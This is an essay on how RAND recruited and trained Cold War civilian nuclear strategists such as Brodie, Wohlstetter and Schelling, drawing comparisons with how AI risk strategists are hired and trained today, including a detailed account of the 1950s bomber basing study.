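# How Cold War nuclear strategists were trained, and what it teaches about training AI risk strategists

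## The civilian nuclear strategists and their AI counterparts

Civilian nuclear strategists, also called defense intellectuals, were analysts from outside the armed forces who worked on how the United States should deploy, threaten to use, or limit its nuclear weapons. The profession developed in the late 1940s and the 1950s. Most of its members came from university disciplines such as economics, political science and physics, and most of the early ones worked at some point for RAND, a research corporation that began as an Air Force project and became independent in 1948. By the early 1960s, some were advising the secretary of defense. A similar occupation is now forming around the risks of advanced AI, and nuclear strategy is its closest precedent.

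### The people and the dates

Bernard Brodie was the first of the civilian nuclear strategists. He had a doctorate in international relations from the University of Chicago and was teaching at Yale when, in the autumn of 1945, he published what he later called the first analytical paper on the military implications of nuclear weapons. He recalled that the job fell to him because few other civilians were interested in military strategy. The paper grew into two chapters of a 1946 book, *The Absolute Weapon*, and Brodie moved to RAND in 1951. In *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1979) credited him above anyone else with helping others think about how to survive in a world with nuclear weapons.

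Schelling went from RAND's senior staff to Harvard and published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, a study of threats and bargaining between rivals who share an interest in avoiding disaster. Albert Wohlstetter led RAND's research on protecting American bombers from surprise attack. His wife Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian, wrote a well-known study of why the attack on Pearl Harbor came as a surprise. Zarate, Rowen and colleagues later collected the couple's writings in one volume. By about 1960, Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, had worked on weapons and strategy at RAND for eleven years and had advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal civil defense office. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, moved from RAND to the Pentagon, a move Li (2016) traces.

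Together, these careers cover most of the Cold War. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by testing its first bomb in 1949. Wohlstetter publicized his worries about the bombers in 1958 and 1959. In 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, hired many of RAND's strategists. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1968, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear forces. The debate then turned back to fighting a nuclear war. In January 1974, according to Physics Today's *Civil defense in limited war*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst, announced plans for missiles of unprecedented accuracy, and his department raised the possibility of a limited nuclear war. Betts (2011), in *Should Strategic Studies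 Survive?*, describes an impasse in nuclear strategy late in the Cold War, after which scholars turned to conventional military operations and to theory with more evidence behind it.

### Why officers' experience seemed of little help

Before 1945, air forces wore an enemy down over months of bombing, while armies and navies did the same on land and at sea. Officers had just learned, through heavy losses, how to fight this way. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, argued that the atomic bomb changed the timing of violence more than the amount. Ordinary explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but a war that had taken years might now take days. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, was now to prevent them.

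Brodie thought the greatest danger was that American commanders would fail to adjust. He was thinking of the French General Staff of 1940 and of the American admirals who denied that aircraft threatened battleships, then neglected to fit the antiaircraft guns that might have protected the ships. He believed officers had to be ready to dismiss their experience of the recent war as possibly irrelevant, though he granted that they had on the whole performed brilliantly in it.

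Some thirty years on, Brodie claimed in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that civilians had produced virtually all the basic ideas about nuclear weapons and that the military had been "strictly consumers". He attributed this to officers seeing deterrence as a by-product of strength and disliking a doctrine that hands the initiative to the enemy. Brodie was a civilian strategist himself, so he had a stake in the claim, and his argument from inexperience applies equally to civilians, since none of them had fought a nuclear war either. But the civilians had methods that did not depend on that experience. Betts notes that Brodie wanted a discipline of strategy modelled on economics, and that theories of nuclear deterrence then flourished while empirical studies of war lagged. Officers kept the job of choosing targets. General Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, the force that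 operated American bombers and long-range missiles, gave the officers' view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Ducks Line Up*: "Only people without responsibility can ignore unlikely possibilities."

### Four ideas and one example

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by making him expect to lose more than he gains. Brodie saw in 1946 that a good chance of retaliation, or the adversary's belief in one, is enough to deter him.

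Suppose two countries, A and B, each own 100 missiles, and each missile can destroy a city. B keeps its missiles on ten bases, ten to a base, and one of A's missiles has a 90 percent chance of destroying a base and everything on it. A fires two missiles at each base, 20 in all. Each base has a 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred, chance of surviving both. On average B keeps one missile out of its 100, and about nine times in ten it keeps none. A still has 80 missiles, and B has almost no deterrent left, even though the two arsenals started out equal.

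In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so matching the Soviet arsenal was not enough. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if those bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack was about one in a million.

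Surviving is only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. If B scraps 60 of its missiles and puts the other 40 on submarines that A cannot find, all 40 survive. If four in five then clear each of the four remaining hurdles, 40 × 0.8⁴, or about 16, destroy their targets. B now has fewer than half as many missiles as A but a far better deterrent.

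If two sides each keep their missiles on ten crowded bases, a crisis is dangerous even when neither wants war, because each knows that whoever fires first disarms the other. Strategic stability means that neither side has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. In a RAND paper of December 1958, Schelling argued that stability mattered rather than equal numbers of weapons. This led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons able to hit only cities are safer than weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles, because the accurate ones give both sides a reason to strike first.

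Arms control means limiting weapons to make war less likely or less destructive, rather than abolishing them. Suppose country A builds interceptors that stop nine in ten incoming missiles. The number of country B's missiles that get through falls from 16 to two, and B needs 320 missiles, eight times as many as before, to get 16 through again. If B builds them, both countries have spent heavily and neither is safer. A treaty against interceptors would have prevented this spending, and SALT I effectively cancelled a real American interceptor system. Brodie took the cancellation as evidence that arms control agreements do more to prevent waste than to improve security.

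He never accepted Wohlstetter's title, though. He thought the balance of terror had never been delicate, because leaders shrink from monumental risks unless they have motives far stronger than any Wohlstetter had described. We can calculate what A could do to B from the number of missiles, as above, but not whether A's leaders would ever want to do it.

### The AI risk strategist

An AI risk strategist advises governments, companies or the public on large-scale risks from advanced AI and what to do about them. The work is narrower than "AI safety". *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) finds at least four meanings of that phrase: research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, testing them for dangerous capabilities, engineering for reliability, and designing institutions to govern the most advanced development.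 Strategists work mainly on the last, but they need a working knowledge of the other three.

In 2026, AI risk strategists have many employers. In the federal government, these include White House offices, Congress and agencies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes the formal powers of these bodies from the informal influence of think tanks and advocacy groups, which have no authority but can sway those who do. States also hire strategists. The *Opportunities Board* is a job site that grew out of Effective Altruism, a movement to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One of its 2026 listings is for a fellow to work in the California Department of Technology until June 2027, advising on frontier AI safety.

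Independent institutes also employ AI strategists. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in London and Washington, offered research fellows up to £103,500 or $170,000 in the Effective Altruism listings. Another of the listings, for a "technical governance researcher", gives a fair picture of the daily work, which includes analyzing policies and standards, writing reports for policymakers, and designing tests and threat models. University centers such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology do similar work, as do parts of RAND itself. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project helped to found in 1945, introduced a group of AI policy fellows in October 2026. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) covers their subjects, which range from the evaluation of AI models for government use to biosecurity. Government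 testing bodies in Washington and London employ some strategists, and so do the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. No single employer is as central to the field as RAND was in the 1950s.

### What the comparison covers

Wallsten, an economist who runs a Washington think tank, compares how experts responded to nuclear weapons and to AI as new strategic problems. He doesn't claim that the two technologies are equally dangerous, so he avoids the usual quarrel over that question. On his account, RAND and researchers close to it took about fifteen years to develop a working vocabulary, including terms such as second-strike capability and crisis stability. He finds nothing equivalent in AI governance and proposes a new research institute to fill the gap. One can think AI much less dangerous than nuclear weapons, or much more, and still want to know how the nuclear strategists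 learned to do their work.

Most writing on the nuclear analogy doesn't discuss how experts were trained. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorts them into four areas, none of which is the training of experts: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warns of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Her selection somewhat favors that conclusion. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or without recommending anything, so outright skeptics were less likely to be included. One skeptic,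 Gibbons (2026), argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The differences that recur in this literature matter for training as well as for treaties. The state built the bomb, but private firms lead AI development. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. A strategist at RAND could get the essential facts from one client, the Air Force, but an AI strategist needs facts held by companies with a commercial interest in the conclusions. AI also involves many more players. Wallsten points out that 1950s game theory dealt largely with two players, which suited a contest between two superpowers but is much less suited to dozens of states and thousands of firms.

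AI capabilities are also hard to observe. An essayist for the Modern War Institute at West Point recalls that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and expects no comparable way to detect the first superintelligent AI. The missile example above depends on being able to count the missiles. AI also changes quickly, perhaps too quickly for anyone to spend fifteen years developing a vocabulary. Hatz suspects that the most apt nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

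Nuclear strategists also worked with bad information about weapons that kept changing, so the last two differences are easy to overstate. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, judged that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile was unlikely. The evidence that he was wrong was secret, and Wohlstetter showed how much of Blackett's optimism depended on that judgment. Wohlstetter's colleagues found one missile whose estimated cost had risen more than fiftyfold in eight years. Brodie noted that Wohlstetter's own article on vulnerable bombers appeared just before missiles in underground silos and on submarines made the problem outdated.

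In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes a lot of resources to build and depends on physical equipment that outsiders can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but cheap and easy to obtain, he looks to genetic engineering as a model instead.

### What one case can prove

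The nuclear profession is a single case, and we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without it. Wallsten says it is impossible to know whether the same concepts, and the same uneasy peace, would have emerged without RAND. Hatz reports the same two cautions from other scholars in her review. The absence of nuclear war is equally consistent with the strategists having prevented one, having made no difference, or having raised the danger while war was avoided by luck.

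The limited evidence conflicts on the narrower question of whether their ideas would have emerged without them. Wallsten writes that the concepts were not obvious. Brodie, who had a better claim to the credit than most, said that the main points of his 1946 essay, including the need to protect the retaliatory force, would have seemed fairly obvious to anyone who thought about the matter at the time. He wrote it at Yale, before RAND was an independent organization. But in 1958 Wohlstetter could still name Winston Churchill, Blackett and the leaders of both American parties as believers in an automatic balance. So the general idea was available early, but without prompting, people did not work out in detail whether the bombers would survive. Even that work had a doubtful effect on policy. Wohlstetter's team recommended concrete shelters for the bombers, the Air Force refused, and according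 to Brodie the bombers still had none some twenty years later.

The case can support two more modest kinds of claim. It can show that something is possible, for instance that civilians with no experience of a kind of war can, within about fifteen years, supply the terms a government uses to discuss it. It can also show in some detail how a profession goes wrong, by following particular recommendations, careers and omissions through the documents, though this requires caution because strategists such as Brodie and Schelling wrote a good part of their own history. Mistakes that came from the physics of missiles may have no parallel in AI. Mistakes that came from how a small group recruited, paid and believed its own members are more likely to recur, because they did not depend on the weapon.

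## Who was recruited, and by what routes

RAND found most of its early strategists through people it already knew. Friedman (1963), in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, described a "scouting system" that had quietly drawn people from the scientific and university centers of the West Coast and the Northeast since 1948 and had changed little by 1963. Many of the friendships RAND relied on dated from the Second World War, when many scientists worked on military problems.

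### The wartime scientists

Radar and other new weapons reached the armed forces faster than officers could work out how to use them, so commanders asked scientists for help. The British called this work operational research. Scientists collected data on recent operations, looked for the factors that had decided the results, and predicted how a change in tactics would affect them.

*Scientists At War*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's *American Heritage* account of RAND's beginnings, gives an example from Patrick Blackett, the physicist whose later optimism about the hydrogen bomb Wohlstetter criticized. In 1941 British aircraft were attacking German submarines but sinking few. The crews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine that saw the aircraft two minutes ahead could dive that far. Blackett's group found that this estimate was right on average but a bad guide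 to tactics, because the pilot no longer knew where a submarine was once it had dived 100 feet, and he almost always missed. The submarines he could hit were the ones he had surprised, which had reached only about 25 feet. The command changed the setting to 25 feet, and captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

Blackett's colleagues in this work included physicists, astronomers, physiologists, zoologists and economists. He joked to American officers that the British had tried every profession except lawyers. They took him seriously, and the Army Air Forces hired a lawyer, the future Supreme Court justice John Marshall Harlan, as their first chief of operations research. By the end of the war every American air unit had its own analysis division, and some scientists sat with the generals in Washington as they planned operations.

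General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected these people to return to better-paid jobs as soon as the war ended. He thought a university could not handle the secrets, civil service salaries were too low to retain the staff, and a private company would have a conflict of interest. He chose a company anyway, Douglas Aircraft in Santa Monica, whose president was an old hunting and fishing friend and the father of Arnold's daughter-in-law. Arnold gave Douglas $10 million of leftover research money, and Project RAND was at work by March 1946. Frank Collbohm, the Douglas engineer who ran it, later told Congress that no existing government agency had been suitable for "buying brains rather than bolts and nuts."

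### The case for social scientists

Many of RAND's first staff came from the aircraft industry, according to a talk RAND gave in about 1955. A smaller group came from the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime office that the mathematician Warren Weaver had directed. Three of Weaver's former staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, joined a RAND section whose job was to measure "military worth", or how much a weapon or tactic contributes to winning a war. Williams, an astronomer by training, was RAND's fifth employee.

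The section had to decide what kinds of knowledge it needed. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes a December 1946 meeting at which Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay close to hard data such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, arguing that results would become less reliable the further the analysis moved from such data. Helmer wanted to study how people decide under uncertainty, which requires some knowledge of how people and governments behave. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position.

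In the usual story, Williams then persuaded RAND to hire social scientists. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes him telling General Curtis LeMay, who supervised RAND for the air staff, that the project needed every branch of human knowledge. Kaplan credits the idea to Helmer and says Williams adopted it partly out of enthusiasm for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mathematicians could calculate each country's best strategy only if someone else could tell them what each country valued. Many of the engineers regarded social science as soft, and Collbohm at first saw little use for the new departments, but Williams won over both him and LeMay.

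Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams insisted on social scientists. He notes that the section seems to have included some from the beginning, as the wartime panel had. I think his caution is justified, because it makes RAND's mix of disciplines look more like a wartime habit that Williams defended against engineers who would have let it lapse than like Williams's own insight.

Williams then organized an invitation-only conference in New York from September 19 to 24, 1947. RAND published a verbatim record, *New York Conference of Social Scientists*, in 1948, and its catalogue describes the meeting as the first step towards a social science program. The guests included Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologist Hans Speier, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the screenwriter Leo Rosten. Weaver said in his opening address that he assumed everyone present was devoted to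 "what can broadly be called the rational life."

The conference brought in recruits, though more slowly than popular accounts suggest. Hitch went on to lead the economics department and Speier the social scientists, but Brodie took four years to follow them.

### How many, how old, and how qualified

Hounshell writes that Project RAND had more than 200 professionals less than two years after it began. American Heritage puts the staff at 150 in autumn 1947, and Friedman gives about 255 for 1948. These figures are compatible if Friedman counted the whole payroll. He also reports that RAND grew by 10 percent a year. At that rate, 255 people would become about 1,065 in fifteen years, close to the nearly 1,100 employees he gives for 1963, of whom about 730 were researchers.

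Prasad and Schneider exaggerate when they describe the first 200 as America's leading academics. In the talk of about 1955, RAND said that more than half of its professional staff had graduate degrees and more than a quarter had doctorates. So a large minority had no graduate degree, several years into the period that made RAND famous.

Friedman's statement that almost all the researchers of 1963 had a doctorate is also hard to believe. Of every 100 professionals in 1955, 27 had doctorates. At 10 percent growth a year, those 100 would have become about 214 by 1963. Even if every new hire had a doctorate and nobody left, only 141 of the 214, or about two thirds, would have had one. Friedman could be right only if much of the 1955 staff had left or if he defined "researcher" more narrowly.

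The average age of RAND's staff in 1950 was under 30, according to Prasad and Schneider, who take the figure from Alex Abella's history *Soldiers of Reason*. Hounshell and Kaplan give no average to compare it with. The figure is plausible for a staff with many junior engineers, but the people who became known as strategists were older. Nathan Leites, an expert on Soviet politics, was 34 or 35 when he joined in 1947. Wohlstetter was 37 when he arrived and Brodie about 40. The young strategists came later in the decade, including Alain Enthoven, an economist who arrived at 26 with a new doctorate and later ran systems analysis at the Pentagon.

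The most famous part-time recruit was John von Neumann, the mathematician who had founded game theory and worked on the atomic bomb. Williams signed him up as a consultant in December 1947. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND paid him $200 a month, about an average salary then, for the thoughts he had while shaving. Kaplan confirms the appointment and the date but doesn't mention the money or the shaving, so that part of the story may well be true but is less certain.

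### Friends, spouses and summer visitors

Albert Wohlstetter's hiring is the best documented, because he described it in an interview with the Pentagon's historians, the OSD Historical Office (1986). He had no experience analyzing strategic policy. During the war he had studied the German labor force for a government planning committee, then managed quality control and production in a war plant. Afterwards he worked for a company that made prefabricated houses. Friedman wrote that he made a fortune there, but according to Akarinohon's *Albert Wohlstetter*, the company went out of business in 1951 and left him looking for a job.

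Albert Wohlstetter came to RAND through his wife, Roberta, who already worked there. The couple had run into three old acquaintances in Santa Monica, Helmer, J.C.C. McKinsey and Abe Girshick, who all worked at RAND. Albert had known them through mathematical logic and statistics. He later called logic "a very, very small world", with little more than a dozen specialists in the United States before the war. They helped Roberta get a job under Speier, writing abstracts of books for the staff. In 1951 Albert wanted to return to a university in the East, but Roberta wanted to stay in California. She arranged for him to meet Hitch, the two men got on, and RAND hired him as a consultant in the mathematics department. Three months later he began the study of bomber bases that established his reputation.

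A formal selection process in 1951 would probably have rejected him, because he was in his late thirties, his company had failed, and he had published nothing on strategy. His friends knew he was good at finding the weak assumption in other people's calculations, which an application form would have missed. This is the strongest argument for hiring through networks, and it applies mainly to new fields, where nobody has relevant experience and credentials are little help in judging candidates.

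Physicists also got into RAND through people they knew. In *Early RAND*, a collection of staff memories that Digby (2001) compiled, Carl Greifinger recalled moving to California in 1955 to teach at a university. His wife Phyllis, also a physicist, was pregnant and wanted to keep working. Hal Brode, who had been a graduate student with them at Cornell, helped her get consulting work in RAND's engineering department, some of which she could do at home. Three years later Carl decided he disliked academic life, and Brode helped him get a job in RAND's physics department.

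Economists often came through the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago that was turning economics into a mathematical subject. Hounshell found that many RAND economists had worked with Cowles, and many Cowles economists with RAND. In 1949 RAND contracted with Cowles for research on resource allocation. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize, joined Cowles in 1947 while still looking for a thesis topic and spent the summer of 1948 at RAND. Helmer asked him how a whole country could be said to have preferences, as game theory requires. Arrow wrote up his answer the next summer, and it became both a RAND report and his dissertation.

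Summer visits like these let RAND and the visitor try each other out. The mathematician Richard Bellman spent a couple of summers as a consultant, found the problems exciting enough to give up a tenured post at Stanford, and joined full time in 1952. Department heads controlled their own budgets and appointments, so they could hire without convincing a central committee. The drawback was that each department tended to recruit from its head's acquaintances. Schelling told Friedman that professors went to RAND for the good salaries, the climate, the prestige and the freedom from teaching, and because they knew their work would have an effect on the world.

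### Which disciplines came in

In the first half of 1949 the three engineering departments, missiles, electronics and aircraft, took 62 percent of RAND's research budget. Mathematics had 12 percent, social science 11, nuclear physics 9 and economics 6. Economics, the discipline that did most to shape American defense policy in the 1960s, had the smallest share. These shares are only a rough guide to staff numbers, because the electronics department spent most of its money on contracts with outside firms. By 1963 RAND had eleven departments. A single department, social sciences, covered politics, sociology, history and everything else about how foreign societies work.

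Chalmers Johnson, a scholar of East Asia, thought RAND was weakest here. He argued in *A Litany of Horrors*, his review of Abella's book, that RAND never acquired the ethnographic and linguistic knowledge needed to study real societies, and that its conclusions about the Third World and counterinsurgency during the Vietnam War were badly wrong as a result. His criticism is overstated when applied to RAND's work on the Soviet Union. RAND began a large investigation of the Soviet economy in late 1948 with Harvard's Russian Research Center. Abram Bergson and Alexander Gerschenkron led the work and brought in many of their graduate students. Leites, who was born in St. Petersburg, worked from the writings of Lenin and Stalin.

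But most of this expertise concerned one country, the Soviet Union, and much of it dealt with prices, output and published doctrine. RAND could not easily have sent anyone to live among Soviet officials, but it could have hired people who had lived in Southeast Asia. It had no rule against anthropology, since Mead was invited to the 1947 conference and the mathematicians later hired an anthropologist, but few people at RAND knew which anthropologists to contact.

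### Who stayed out

RAND's researchers were almost all men, and their wives competed in a cooking club. The two women described above both came with husbands and began in marginal jobs, one abstracting books and the other consulting part time. Roberta Wohlstetter had not completed her doctorate, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, so her sex may not have been the only reason she started so low. But her husband, who had no background in the subject either, started as a consultant to the mathematicians. Recruiting through a network of men who had met in wartime research offices and graduate departments would have produced a mostly male staff even without prejudice in hiring, though there was probably some.

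Security clearance, the government's permission to see secret material, was a harder barrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear weapons research, refused its special clearances to everyone at RAND until July 1947, when LeMay pressured it. In 1955 so many recruits were waiting for clearance that RAND's building could not hold them, and Phyllis Greifinger worked in a rented office.

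The clearance process could threaten people who had already proved their worth. Bellman had serious trouble keeping his clearance, and some colleagues shunned him during that time. Hounshell could not tell from Bellman's autobiography whether they suspected him of being a communist or had heard that he gave the FBI the names of communists he had known at Princeton. Bellman kept his clearance, and Hounshell thinks he was probably RAND's most distinguished mathematician. We know about his case because he won it, but anyone RAND's scouts passed over because of similar acquaintances would not appear in the histories.

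Critics of the Cold War are absent for a similar reason. A critic would have needed a friend at RAND, a willingness to work for the Air Force, and a clearance. Lacking any one of these could rule him out without RAND ever turning him down.

### Did recruits already agree?

Abella wrote that RAND did not test recruits' ideology and did not need to, because those who joined "knew what they were signing on for" and accepted the view that the country was in a life-and-death struggle with the Soviet Union. RAND itself gave no such test, but government investigators did ask about political loyalties when deciding on security clearances.

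Late in 1951 four RAND analysts secretly worked out what hydrogen bombs would do. Hitch, Brodie and the physicist Ernst Plesset calculated that 55 of them could kill 35 million people in Soviet cities. The engineer Jim Lipp found that using them on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even in the best case. He nearly vomited, and after three weeks he left the project. The other three were also horrified, but they agreed that the United States had to build the bomb, and according to American Heritage they hardly discussed the question.

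RAND's staff argued fiercely, but usually about means rather than ends. They told the Air Force that its bases were vulnerable and that some of its favorite bombers were a waste of money. Friedman concluded that they rarely questioned the Air Force's view of the Cold War itself. Roger Hagan, a Harvard historian he interviewed, complained that RAND took an everlasting conflict for granted and had not tried to think about how to end it.

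It is less clear that people joined because of this view. Schelling listed the salary first among the attractions. Wohlstetter came because his wife liked California, Phyllis Greifinger because her husband had a teaching job nearby, and Bellman because of the mathematics. In the remarks Kaplan quotes, Weaver appealed to his audience's faith in reason and didn't mention communism. They may all have been convinced cold warriors too. Most Americans with their education probably were in 1951, during a war in Korea that almost everyone believed Moscow was directing. If so, Abella's remark applies to the country as much as to RAND.

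Network hiring probably preserved the agreement. A scout who asks his friends for names gets people who resemble his friends, and then those people become scouts. This does little harm while the whole country agrees. By 1963 Friedman easily found a Harvard historian who rejected RAND's premises, but RAND was still recruiting as it had in 1948.

### Open advertisements in AI

An AI risk strategist today can find a job without knowing anybody. The Centre for the Governance of AI advertised its research fellowships on a public job board, and a candidate turned down by one institute can apply to many others. Most of these jobs outside government don't require a security clearance, so the state has much less say over who enters the field.

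But an advertisement reaches only the people who see it, and that board and 80,000 Hours both grew out of Effective Altruism. By the time they apply for anything, people in that movement have often concluded that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If employers draw heavily on them, Abella's remark could become true of AI strategy even if no selection committee asks candidates for their opinions.

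I would not assume that AI strategy has repeated RAND's pattern, because its employers are more varied and its critics have their own institutes and journals. But thirty institutes that recruit from one community could still have a narrower range of opinion than one large institute that recruits from ten. The useful figures for any fellowship are how many entrants the staff already knew, how many came through the same movement, and how many doubted before they joined that the risk from AI was large.

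Open competitions have their own weakness, which RAND's looser methods avoided. Selectors who face hundreds of applications tend to look for previous work on the subject, and in a field this young, most people who have done any are already in the community. Wohlstetter, whose only relevant experience was in labor statistics and factory quality control, would have had little previous work to show.

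## Learning systems analysis and game theory on the job

RAND called itself "a university without students" and had no graduate school until 1970. New analysts learned by working on projects with experienced colleagues. Li describes how William Kaufmann, a political scientist, learned systems analysis from the economists he worked with. Kaufmann never believed the United States would fight a nuclear war and preferred to plan conventional forces.

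Systems analysis means comparing the costs and effects of whole alternative ways to reach a goal, while also being willing to question the goal. It grew out of wartime operational research, in which scientists usually took the weapon and the aim as given. Blackett's group, for instance, changed the depth at which existing depth charges exploded. RAND had to advise on bombers and bases years ahead, against an enemy who could change his own forces in the meantime. Hounshell explains that the wartime methods were too static for this, so RAND's staff developed others, including computer simulation and linear programming, a technique for finding the best use of limited resources. They hoped to create a complete science of warfare.

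### Drafts, critics and briefings

The clearest record of how a project team worked is the study of bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter began in 1951. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) lists four authors, but its acknowledgments show how much they relied on others. Colleagues advised them on air defense and method, supplied construction data and helped plot the bombers' flight paths. Three more criticized a draft. A separate team under R. L. Belzer investigated the vulnerability of bombers on American bases and independently reached the same result. Wohlstetter printed some of that team's work as an appendix.

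The basing team also wrote short internal papers as it worked. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) put questions to the group studying targets, because the value of a base depends partly on where the targets are. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) offered "tentative findings" from what they called a somewhat primitive look at missile attack, and said the work needed more testing and was getting it. A newcomer who read such papers could see how an argument developed, including when it was still weak.

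Analysts received plenty of criticism from colleagues. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, thanked 33 colleagues by name for criticism and advice, including Schelling, Helmer, Speier and Brodie, who came to reject Wohlstetter's view that the balance of terror was delicate. Prasad and Schneider describe the comments on circulated drafts as combative, and write that new ideas had to pass "murder boards", panels of colleagues who tried to destroy an argument before an outsider could. They don't describe a particular session, so it is hard to tell how regularly these were held. Air Force analysts did use them, and Glenn Kent, a general who ran the service's analysis office, recommended no-holds-barred murder boards in a memoir that RAND published in 2008.

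According to a later RAND study of the same problem, the work began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and ended its first phase in 1953. The team briefed the Air Staff and several commands before publishing the full report in April 1954. Analysts therefore had to defend their conclusions to officers who knew how bombers operated and could spot an impractical assumption that a fellow economist might miss.

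RAND's analysts eventually taught systems analysis to their clients. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) writes up lectures from a one-week course for Air Force audiences. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000), a reprint of a 1964 book, collects lectures for officials who would use analysis rather than produce it. The lectures in Quade were meant to point out the method's weaknesses and possible abuses, and they used the basing study as a case history. RAND's own strategists were still learning mostly by apprenticeship when it had a formal course for its clients.

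### A study that maximized the wrong quantity

RAND's first large systems analysis failed. Edwin Paxson, one of the mathematicians from the wartime panel, led a search for the way to bomb the Soviet Union that would do the most damage for the least cost. His team calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs and finished in the days after the discovery of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. According to Prasad and Schneider, the conclusions were simplistic and misleading, and war planners found little use for them.

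An invented example shows a problem with maximizing damage per dollar. Suppose a fixed budget buys either 1,000 slow, cheap bombers or 400 fast, expensive ones, each carrying one bomb. Soviet defenses shoot down half of the slow bombers before they reach their targets but only a tenth of the fast ones. The slow force delivers 500 bombs and the fast force 360, so the slow force does more damage per dollar. But it also loses 500 crews, while the fast force loses 40. A computer can't settle whether 140 more bombs on target are worth losing 460 more crews.

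RAND's analysts kept running into what Hounshell calls the "specification problem". The questions were what exactly they were maximizing, what they should maximize, and whether a best answer was possible at all when so much about a nuclear war was uncertain. Comparing more configurations doesn't help, because the best of 400,000 options by a bad measure may still be a bad option.

The outline of RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* recommends intermediate goals, which are useful but never final, and cites the basing study as a source of examples. It rejects maximizing a single performance figure as too narrow, and other objectives as "broad but empty". "National security" would be an example of the second kind, since no one can calculate how much a bomber adds to it.

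### Where to put the bombers

The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and reconnaissance versions by 1956. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from American bases. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases in the United States and, when war began, move them to a network of about 70 bases overseas and operate from roughly half of those.

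The question could have been where to build those bases most cheaply. Wohlstetter's team asked instead which whole system of bases would give the force the most striking power between 1956 and 1961. They considered four distances: from a base to its targets, to good entry points into Soviet air defenses, to supplies in the United States, and to the Soviet bases from which an attack might come. They then compared four systems:

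- Advanced overseas bases, from which bombers would fight close to the Soviet Union.
- Intermediate overseas bases, farther back.
- Air refueling, with bombers flying from the United States and meeting tanker aircraft on the way.
- Ground refueling, with bombers flying from the United States and landing briefly overseas for fuel.

Extending a bomber's range was expensive. A B-47 system that used tankers to reach 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one that reached 1,750 miles without them, and one that reached 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. If flying distance had been the only consideration, the best bases would have been those closest to the targets. But operating a bomber wing from overseas in peacetime added more than 50 percent to its cost, whereas a refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing based in the United States.

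But those bases were also the easiest for the Soviets to attack. A third of the planned operating bases were within range of Soviet light bombers, and about five sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar could give little warning. On most of the overseas bases, a single 40-kiloton bomb would probably destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft in the open. The team estimated that one mass attack without adequate warning could also destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States. With adequate warning, most could take off in time, keeping losses under 20 percent.

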